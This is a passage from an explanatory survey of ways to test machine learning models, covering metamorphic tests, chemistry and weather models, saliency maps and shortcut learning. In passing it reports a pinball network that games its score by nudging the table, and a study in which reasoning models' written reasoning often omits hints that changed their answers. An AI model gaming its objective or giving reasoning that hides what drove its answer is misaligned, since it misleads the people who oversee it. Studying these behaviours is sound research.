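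After the run, someone has to interpret the violations. If 1,000 pairs produce 60 violations and 50 of those are falls of less than 0.001, the lender may reasonably ignore those 50. If the other ten all involve self-employed applicants, they probably have a common cause. *Bug or not Bug?* says that this interpretation is currently done entirely by hand, and that a system with no violations can still contain faults.

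### CheckList and tests of language models

Language was an early use of these tests in machine learning. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argued that held-out accuracy often overestimates how well language models perform. Their method, CheckList, asks testers to list the abilities a model needs, such as handling negation, and to test each ability separately. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook-style survey, defines its three types of test:

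- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. For example, a model that rates the sentiment of reviews should call "I did not enjoy the flight" negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "The food was awful" to a review should not make its rating more positive.

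Only invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, because a minimum functionality test requires a known correct answer. The loan test is directional. Testers need directional tests as well as invariance tests because a model that gives the same answer for every input passes every invariance test.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to three language tasks and found critical failures in both commercial and leading research models. The team behind a commercial sentiment model found new bugs it could act on, even though it had already tested the model extensively. In another study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. These results are for models from 2020, and bug counts don't show how serious the bugs were.

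Researchers have since applied the approach to large language models. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collects 191 relations from the literature and implements 36 of them in a program called LLMorph. The researchers ran 561,297 groups of tests on three models across four tasks. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same group, names the models as GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2 and reports an average failure rate of 18%, with rates as high as 80% for individual relations.

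Those models are now old, and not all the test failures were model errors. One common relation is that paraphrasing the input should not change the output. But if the tester's program turns "The hotel was not bad" into "The hotel was good", a model that moves its rating from neutral to positive may be right. Both papers treat such false alarms as a major difficulty. Tighter rules can reduce them but probably not eliminate them, because ordinary language is ambiguous.

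Fixing a genuine failure is also harder than in ordinary software, where a failed test usually leads the programmer to a specific piece of code. *From Untestable to Testable* points out that the cause of a language model's failure may lie in billions of parameters trained on data the tester never saw. A developer can change the model's instructions or filter its outputs without removing that cause.

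The range of uses is growing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys tests for invented facts and unfair treatment, as well as tests of systems that look up documents and agents that carry out tasks. It also covers language models that propose the relations and write the tests. *LLMORPH* (2026) releases the 36-relation program as open-source software and invites other researchers to add relations from the remaining 155.

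### Molecules and the rules of chemistry

Chemistry has firmer rules than language. Drug researchers use docking programs to predict how a small molecule sits in a protein, and usually score the prediction by its distance from the position found in experiments. A prediction can score well and still describe an impossible molecule, with two atoms in the same place or bonds of the wrong length.

*PoseBusters* (2023) provides an open-source program that runs physical checks on predicted positions, and reports results on two collections of known structures. Its main finding is that AI-based docking methods fail to generate physically valid positions or to generalise to unfamiliar proteins, though this applies only to the methods of 2023. The checks apply to one output at a time, so they need no paired inputs. Failing a check rules out a position, but many positions that pass will still be wrong.

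In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025), Masters and colleagues ran a directional test on four newer systems: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. These co-folding models jointly predict the shape of a protein and the position of a small molecule in it.

One protein was CDK2, which binds ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP's negatively charged phosphate groups are attracted to positively charged parts of the protein. The researchers replaced the parts of CDK2 that touch ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the forces that normally attract ATP to that site. A model that had learned those forces should have changed its prediction, but the models mostly still placed ATP in the altered site.

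A co-folding model has to put the molecule somewhere, so leaving ATP in the same position is not quite the same as predicting that it still binds, but it does suggest that the models relied on having seen many similar proteins with ATP there. ATP is common in the training data, which makes this shortcut easy to learn. The researchers therefore included a second protein, MEK1, which was not in any of the models' training sets.

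*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, a 2026 study, reports a similar problem in models that predict a protein's shape from its sequence. The predicted shapes stayed the same after mutations that should have changed them, and the models' confidence scores did not reliably indicate the errors. AlphaFold 2 reaches near-experimental accuracy on many natural proteins, so the problem may never affect someone who only wants the shape of an ordinary protein. It is more likely to affect protein designers, because their work is to alter sequences and predict the effects.

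### Whether a weather model has learned physics

Weather forecasting provides the most detailed tests of this kind. A physics-based forecasting model divides the atmosphere into cells and repeatedly solves equations for the movement of air, heat and water. Most AI weather models have no such equations. Developers train them on decades of past weather data, usually ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model. Several of these models forecast more accurately than the best physics-based models by common measures, and they use a tiny fraction of the computing power to run.

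In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested whether Huawei's Pangu-Weather model had learned how the atmosphere works or only which weather map tends to follow which. They started with the average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any single day in the training data. The model would change this average state on its own, so they calculated the change it made in one step and subtracted that from every step. The simulated atmosphere then stayed the same until they disturbed it in one place. In a real atmosphere, a local disturbance spreads at limited speeds. The training had not imposed this limit, and the researchers expected the model to respond everywhere at once.

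One experiment added a region of low pressure about five kilometres up, without the winds that normally go with it. Air should first rush towards the low, and the Earth's rotation should then turn it until it circles the low. In the model, the added wind reached about 5 metres per second after one hour, mostly towards the low. After three hours, it had reached about 10 metres per second and turned clockwise. After six hours, it ran nearly parallel to the lines of equal height, which is roughly the timing that theory predicts.

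In another experiment, weak low-pressure areas over the subtropical Atlantic did not develop, while those more than about 5 hectopascals below normal pressure rapidly became stronger storms. When the researchers removed all water vapour from one of the developing storms, it decayed. This directional test has a clear physical basis, because hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour. The other two experiments, on tropical heating and winter storms, also gave realistic results. Hakim and Masanam chose the tests subjectively and did not run the same ones on a physics-based model, so they claim qualitative agreement and are cautious about the numbers.

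Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, evaluated the same model and judged its forecasts less favourably. Pangu-Weather's grid points are about 28 kilometres apart at the equator, but its forecasts contained too little energy in features smaller than about 500 to 700 kilometres. Its winds also lost too much of the component that pressure and rotation do not balance, which is associated with rising air and rain. Over four days in September 2023, its vertical motion above the sea was about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts on a similar grid.

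These faults affect forecasts that people care about. Pangu-Weather forecast a central pressure of 986 hectopascals for Typhoon Doksuri, which struck east Asia in July 2023, five and a half days ahead. The physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts gave 957, and the actual pressure was 944. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so both forecasts underestimated its strength, Pangu-Weather's by much more.

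The two studies are compatible because Hakim and Masanam mainly tested whether disturbances developed in the right direction and order, while Bonavita tested whether the amounts were right. The training objective partly explains the weak storms. If a model predicts a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place, it is penalized twice, once where it forecast the storm and again where the storm occurred. A blurred storm gets a better score, even though real storms do not look like that.

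### Conservation laws and imperfect references

*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) turned checks like Bonavita's into a standard set of nine measures and applied them to ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020. The total mass of dry air should stay constant during a forecast, and changes in water and energy should match those in ERA5. The first three columns below give the drift in percent per day, where zero is best. The last column gives the wavelength below which a ten-day forecast has lost more than half of the energy it should have.

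| Model | Dry air | Water vapour | Total energy | Detail lost below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | +0.0003 | −0.1014 | −0.0101 | 112 km |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.2703 | −0.0175 | 505 km |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.1849 | −0.0023 | 1,127 km |
| NeuralGCM (hybrid) | −0.0001 | +0.0183 | +0.0029 | 315 km |

Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, both learned entirely from data, drift more than the others in dry air and water. But the physics-based model drifts over four times as fast as GraphCast in total energy, so AI models are not the only ones that conserve energy imperfectly. The physics-based model's developers optimise it for forecasts of a few days, where a small loss of energy matters little. ERA5 doesn't conserve mass and energy perfectly either, because adding observations to it can create or remove both.

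Some physical rules hold only approximately, so the correct residual is not zero. In the middle latitudes, for example, winds and pressure are nearly in balance, but storms disturb that balance. Kasteleyn and colleagues therefore compare each model's departures from balance with those in ERA5. NeuralGCM's winds are closer to perfect balance than ERA5's, which this measure counts as a deviation. A test that rewarded balance alone would have favoured NeuralGCM, even though it simulates too little of the weather that disturbs the balance.

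### The missing butterfly effect

The best-known failure concerns the butterfly effect. In physics-based simulations, tiny errors in the starting conditions grow very fast in thunderstorms and similar areas, then spread to larger scales until they affect the weather of the whole planet. Selz and Craig estimate that this takes about two weeks, which limits how far ahead anyone could forecast even with almost perfect measurements.

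*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023) uses a simple test, which runs several forecasts from almost identical starting conditions and measures how quickly they diverge. In an AI model, the differences grew slowly, with no sign of the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig (2026) repeated the test on several newer models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast early growth. Others did, but only because of numerical noise (errors from the computer's arithmetic), so a test of growth speed alone would have passed them.

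Newer models produce many possible forecasts by design. For *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran or collected 50 forecasts from each of four such models, all starting on 26 June 2021. In every model, errors spread to larger scales over time, as they should. The researchers conclude that the models struggle with the fast early growth of errors at small scales, but the evidence for this is thin. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, three of the models began with errors already near their maximum, so only the ensemble version of NeuralGCM could have shown rapid growth, and it did not. The study also covers only one starting date.

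*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026), however, compares FuXi, an AI model, with WRF, a physics-based one, using starting errors chosen to grow as much as possible. These errors developed similarly in both models and strongly affected the predicted tropical cyclone tracks. AI models may therefore handle organised disturbances well while failing on tiny ones.

### When the better forecast breaks the rule

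In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the missing butterfly effect and the accurate forecasts have the same cause. Training data record the weather on a coarse grid and at intervals of hours, so they leave out the small, fast processes where errors grow fastest. A model that learns only the average effect of these processes on larger weather systems avoids this rapid error growth and can forecast those systems further ahead.

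Pangu-Weather's developers trained four versions, which advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time, so they could be compared in a test. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. With the one-hour version, tiny errors grew much as they do in a physics-based model, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. A weakness of this comparison is that the one-hour version must run 24 times to cover a day, and each run adds error.

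The explanations are easier to tell apart in a simpler system of equations, with 8 slow variables representing large weather patterns and 256 fast ones. The researchers trained 12 networks with the same design and objective on different amounts of this information. The networks trained on all of it showed rapid error growth like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the networks trained on the coarsest data.

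Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models to run backwards and reconstruct past weather. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information, and equations that include them become unstable when a computer runs them in reverse. Yet on ERA5 data a backward model remained useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the forward one. The researchers' explanation is that the model had learned a smoothed version of the atmosphere, which is easier to reverse than the real one. The result therefore doesn't violate the second law of thermodynamics, as it would seem to if the model represented the real atmosphere.

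A forecast that creates mass from nothing is wrong in that respect, however good the model is, but it can still be the most accurate forecast available because all the others are wrong in some respect too. The butterfly effect is a weaker standard than conservation of mass, since much of the evidence for its details comes from physics-based simulations, which also have faults. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that disagreeing with such a simulation does not by itself make an AI model wrong.

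Whether the fault matters depends on how the model is used. It matters little for predicting the position of large weather systems next week, because today's measurement errors are much larger than the tiny errors in question. The smoothing that Bonavita found matters for predicting the strength of a typhoon or calculating rainfall from rising air. Estimating how uncertain a forecast is requires errors to grow at a realistic rate.

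Long simulations raise the greatest concern. Pangu-Weather loses 0.27% of its water vapour a day, which comes to less than 3% over a ten-day forecast. If the loss continued at that rate, most of the atmosphere's water would be gone within a year. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also ask whether the missing small-scale physics explains why AI models poorly predict extremes unlike anything in their training data, but they leave the question open. A model without the butterfly effect is also unsuitable for estimating how far ahead weather is predictable, because it would overestimate the limit.

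### Building a rule into training

Developers can build a known rule into a model instead of waiting for a test to fail. For a single relationship, they can use a shape constraint, which might require that the estimated probability of repayment never falls as income rises. In a model made of decision trees, they can impose this constraint by rejecting any training step that would make the estimate fall as income rises, so that the finished model cannot break the rule for any applicant.

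A softer method adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

$$L = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum \max\big(0,\; f(x_1) - f(x_2)\big)$$

The sum covers pairs in which $x_2$ is the same applicant as $x_1$ but with a higher income. A pair that satisfies the rule adds nothing. The pair with estimates of 0.71 and 0.66 adds $0.05\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight the developer gives the rule relative to fitting the data. Training with this term makes violations less common, but some may remain, especially among applicants unlike those in the training pairs.

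Such rules can improve a model when data are scarce. In *Addressing Low-Quality Domain Knowledge in Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, Bielski (2025) used a penalty based on the permitted states of an engineering system and reduced prediction error by up to 40% with less training data. The method also tolerated some errors in the knowledge. But in classifying images and predicting patients' health, he found that category systems designed for other purposes could make models significantly worse.

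A constraint can also reveal a conflict between a rule and the data. *Data Validation Utilizing Expert Knowledge and Shape Constraints* (2024) describes training a constrained model and looking for data that it fits badly. The method found faults that experts had trouble identifying in measurements from a friction test bench. It works because a model with a correct constraint fits valid data better than invalid data. But on the pneumonia records, a rule that asthma never lowers risk could make the asthmatic patients' data look faulty, although the hospitals had recorded their survival correctly.

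Once a developer builds a rule into a model, passing a test of that rule is no longer evidence that the model is sound in other ways. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones pass the income test without a constraint. If a lender thinks a model is as likely to be sound as not, a pass raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to about 83%. If a constraint guarantees that every model passes, the probability stays at 50%. The test can still catch a programming mistake in the constraint, and the borrower still benefits from the rule.

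For example, a constraint could stop the pneumonia model from lowering a patient's predicted risk because of asthma. The model would then pass an asthma test perfectly, but it could still treat chest pain and chronic lung disease as signs of lower risk. It could even satisfy the constraint by ignoring asthma altogether. Editing the asthma curve by hand creates the same problem if someone later uses that curve as evidence of the model's quality.

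NeuralGCM's good conservation results need the same caution. It combines learned components with a solver for the equations of large-scale air movement, so its stability comes partly from its design. Its dry-air figure is even weaker evidence, because Kasteleyn and colleagues calculate dry air mostly from surface pressure, which they took from ERA5 for NeuralGCM. The near-zero drift therefore largely reflects the reference data.

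Tests are more informative when they check rules that the developers did not build into the model. The developers of FourCastNet 3, one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, trained it partly to match the real distribution of energy across large and small weather features. As expected, its energy at each scale was realistic. But it did not reproduce the known movement of energy from smaller features to larger ones, which the training objective did not directly require. A developer with ten trustworthy rules could build in seven and keep three for testing. If the developer then retrains the model to fix its failures on those three, the next test needs new rules, because the three have become part of training.

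## Checking a model's reasons against expert expectations

An automatic test catches only the faults that someone thought to test for. Adding ink to photographs of unmarked moles would reveal that the skin-cancer model is detecting ink, but only a tester who already suspected ink would try it. A dermatologist could notice the problem without suspecting ink beforehand if she could see that the model's output depended on the skin beside the mole. Developers of image models usually try to show this with a saliency map, a picture marking the parts of an input that, according to an explanation method, influenced the output.

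### How LIME explains a prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced an explanation method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It explains one prediction at a time and works on any model, because it only alters the input and records the output. For a photograph, the steps are:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
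2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a wolf.
4. Decide how much each copy should count, so that copies closer to the original count more.
5. Fit a simple model that predicts the recorded outputs from which patches are visible, using only a limited number of patches.
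6. Read off the simple model's weight for each patch and highlight the patches with the largest weights.

The simple model is a weighted sum, and step 5 chooses its weights to make this total error small:

$$\sum_i \pi_x(z_i)\,\big(f(z_i) - g(z_i')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z_i) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, z_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, $z_i$ is the $i$-th altered copy, and $z_i'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible in that copy. The model under examination outputs $f(z_i)$, and the simple model estimates that output as $g(z_i')$. $D$ measures the distance between a copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's influence $\pi_x$ falls with distance.

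Suppose a photograph has only three patches, showing an animal's face, its body and snow, and the model gives it a 0.90 probability of showing a wolf. Hiding the face lowers the probability to 0.85, hiding the body lowers it to 0.88, and hiding the snow lowers it to 0.20. Hiding both the face and the snow lowers it to 0.15. A simple model that starts at 0.13 and adds 0.05 for a visible face, 0.02 for a visible body and 0.70 for visible snow reproduces all five probabilities. LIME would therefore highlight the snow.

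A weighted sum rarely matches a real model this closely, even for small changes to one photograph. Using patches also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no selection of patches can explain. A photograph with grey holes may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output for it may be a poor guide to how the model treats ordinary photographs. And because LIME chooses the copies at random, its explanations are uncertain, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues users should not overlook.

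Other methods use the network's internal workings. Gradient methods calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and divides it among the parts of the network that produced it, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share.

### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad model on purpose to test whether explanations help people. They trained it on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the model misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow.

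At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model and 12 named snow or the background as something it might use. After they saw LIME's explanations for the same ten photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 named the background. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. The two errors were also a strong hint. Still, the explanations probably helped, because fewer than half the students had mentioned snow before seeing them.

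Another experiment used a fault in a real collection of online posts. A model that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94.0% of held-out posts right but only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites. LIME showed that the model relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", which occurred almost entirely in the atheism posts. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on held-out posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the websites, at 69.0%. People recruited online, who were not machine learning experts, generally picked this better version from the explanations, whereas the held-out scores alone would have favoured the original.

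Researchers often call such models "Clever Hans" models, after a horse that appeared to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces.

The best-known machine example also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type called a Fisher vector classifier. Both scored very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For horses, the neural network's saliency map highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming their source, and researchers had used the collection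 for years without noticing the tags.

The researchers then tested what the map suggested. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the older classifier became much less confident, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

An unexpected reason isn't always a fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that plays a pinball video game better than people do. Its saliency maps did not highlight the flippers, because it had learned to score without limit by nudging the table so that the ball kept crossing a switch. The network had learned to maximise the score, and the software permitted the trick. A pinball player might call this cheating, and a real machine would probably end the game, but the player's objection is to the goal the developers set.

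In 2020, researchers published many models that appeared to detect COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, taken from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. A model could therefore predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the sources. The models did well on held-out X-rays but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

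Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope. They also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that staff place on an X-ray to mark left and right. To test whether the letters affected the predictions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap lowered the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one. The increase multiplied the odds by about a million. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that such large changes were very unlikely to occur by chance. These figures come from one pair of images, but moving a patient's shoulders to the top of an X-ray also raised the predicted odds.

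Testing in new hospitals would not have revealed every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in patients' positions carried over from one dataset to the other, and that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both. A model could therefore use position or sex and still score well elsewhere, so its reasons are worth examining even after it passes a test on outside data.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

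In the horse and COVID-19 cases, the researchers became suspicious after seeing a saliency map and confirmed the suspicion by altering images. If they had stopped at the map, they would have had to trust the explanation method. An expert may be unable to detect an error in an explanation, because an explanation can be convincing without accurately describing the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which correctly describe how the model reached its output. A map that correctly shows a wolf detector relying on snow is faithful but implausible, and it is useful because it leads the expert to object. If the map instead highlights the wolf's face while the model relies on snow, the expert approves a bad model. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful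 explanation possibly the worst case when, for example, a judge relies on it to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model would not need an explanation. Asking doctors to rate saliency maps therefore measures only how plausible the maps seem. If a developer tries several methods and keeps the one whose maps the doctors like best, the doctors will tend to approve whatever the model does.

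Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation method that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions explained by punctuation and make better decisions, although neither kind of explanation describes how the model works.

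A more direct test is to delete the highlighted parts of an input and check whether the output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag. Researchers can also test an explanation method on models whose reasons they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple review classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but it does not show how well LIME describes a large neural network.

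Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model can be completely faithful, because a simplification always loses something. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. Readable models avoid much of the problem because what people read is the calculation itself, as with the curves in the pneumonia model. But Jacovi and Goldberg would require developers to test claims that a model is readable, too.

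Language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can be very convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg had already noted that training a component to produce human-like explanations does not guarantee that those explanations reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question and, if the model changes its answer to match, checking whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic ran this test on two models. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. A reviewer who relied on the written reasoning in these cases would usually have missed what changed the answer. The test covers only planted hints, however, and newer models have since replaced both.

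### Maps that barely change when the model does

A saliency map can look right for a reason that has nothing to do with the model. Photographs usually show the important object clearly, so a map that merely traces outlines will highlight the object too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several methods with an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output.

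Their main test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes that learning should change substantially.

The maps changed for the plain gradient method and for Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser map from a late layer of the network. They barely changed for guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values while tracing the output back to the pixels. A developer using guided backpropagation could therefore have shown a doctor almost the same map for a trained network and a useless one.

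With integrated gradients, another popular method, randomisation changed which pixels counted for or against the answer. But a bird in the photograph was still recognisable in the map, so a person looking at it could easily miss the change. The method multiplies its measure of sensitivity by the difference between the input and a reference image, so the object's shape appears in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

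Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit in a plausible way, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the data. It uses images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the correct answer, so a map that traces every outline would not show which object matters. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified version of the test. A method that fails the original test may therefore still reflect the model on some data. Passing is also only weak evidence that a method reflects the model, because a map can change with the weights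 and still describe them badly. Developers of new methods still use the test, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where randomising the weights greatly changed the maps.

This matters for the COVID-19 study because DeGrave and colleagues made their maps with an extension of integrated gradients. The maps alone would not have settled whether the models relied on the letters, but swapping the letters provided evidence that did not depend on the explanation method.

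### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the wolf experiment, the shortcut was easy to see, and the students saw photographs chosen to reveal it. A real check may lack both advantages. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens when the person checking the model does not know what to look for.

The researchers planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In one version, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty carried a hospital tag. Other versions used a striped pattern or a slightly blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the planted feature moved more than 85% of other images into the associated category, and as sound only if the figure was below 10%.

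When an image contained the tag, the faulty models' maps usually highlighted it, but so did many maps of sound models that ignored the tag. The researchers scored how closely each map matched one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On the dog photographs, the average scores were 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty models and 0.73 to 0.81 for the sound ones, depending on the method. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could hardly have told whether the model was faulty. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

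The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
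|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly the output depends on something the user names in advance, such as stripes. They were the only explanations that led participants to reject the faulty model, and only after a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective against unknown shortcuts. This slightly understates the value of saliency maps, which lowered unwarned participants' rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 without lowering their rating of the sound one, although people would still use a model they rated 3.

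*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task. A method that could in principle separate faulty models from sound ones might still not help a person who sees only one model and a few maps.

Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that sorts a model's saliency maps into groups with similar patterns, so that a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. On the horse photographs, it separated the maps that highlighted a horse and rider from those that highlighted hurdles or a source tag. It also found a shortcut in the neural network that had seemed sound. The developers had added borders to make photographs square. The borders on aeroplane photographs were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use them.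 People had missed this when they inspected the network's maps for all 20 categories earlier.

A person has to judge which groups are faults, because the program cannot identify them. Common sense is enough to know that a blue border is irrelevant to whether a picture shows an aeroplane, but judging what is irrelevant in an X-ray may take a radiologist.

### When experts have no expectation

Sometimes even the best specialist has no expectation to compare an explanation with. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted several traits that doctors had not thought could be measured from such photographs. They predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in each of two separate groups of patients.

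The medical records provided the correct answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy without asking an expert how the network made its predictions. To look for the network's reasons, they made saliency maps and asked ophthalmologists to describe 100 images for each trait without telling them which trait the network was predicting. For age, smoking and systolic blood pressure, the maps highlighted blood vessels. The researchers found this encouraging, since heart disease affects blood vessels. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. No ophthalmologist could say whether that was right, because nobody knew which part of the eye the network should use to predict sex.

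The maps are also not direct evidence of what the main networks used, because the researchers made the maps with separate, smaller networks that were less accurate than the ones behind the headline results. The maps may still show where a signal exists in the photograph.

Later saliency maps differed on which parts of the retina matter for predicting sex. *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*, a review, lists the regions that different studies found important. In two studies, these were the optic disc and blood vessels. A third, *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021), adds the fovea, the small central area used for sharp vision. Different networks may use different signals, or the saliency methods may highlight different parts of the same signal.

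Researchers have learned more by measuring the eye directly. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work on young adults that used features doctors can name, such as the colour around the optic disc and the paths of blood vessels. Women's photographs had more green and blue, their optic discs were more oval, and one artery ran closer to the fovea. A simple statistical model using such features reached an AUC of 0.779. Doctors can therefore describe some of the real sex differences in the retina, but these features do not obviously account for an AUC of 0.97. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still calls the features behind the networks' predictions elusive.

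Part of the signal may also depend on the patients or the cameras. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the accuracy of Korot and colleagues' model fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside data. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of only 0.80 in a mixed group of eye patients (*Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*). Their network and patients differed from Poplin's, so disease, image quality and training could all contribute to the lower AUC.

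Race is a more troubling case. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays from collections not used in training, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from such images, and that race is therefore irrelevant to reading them.

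The researchers tried to explain the result with factors doctors know about. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, made little difference, and the networks did nearly as well on X-rays of patients with no disease findings.

They then altered the images to find where the signal was. In most cases, performance was almost as high with only a ninth of the X-ray. It also stayed high after a filter removed so much of the broad structure that people could no longer make out any anatomy. When the researchers covered the regions that saliency maps highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The maps showed only part of the signal and would have misled a doctor who read them as a complete account.

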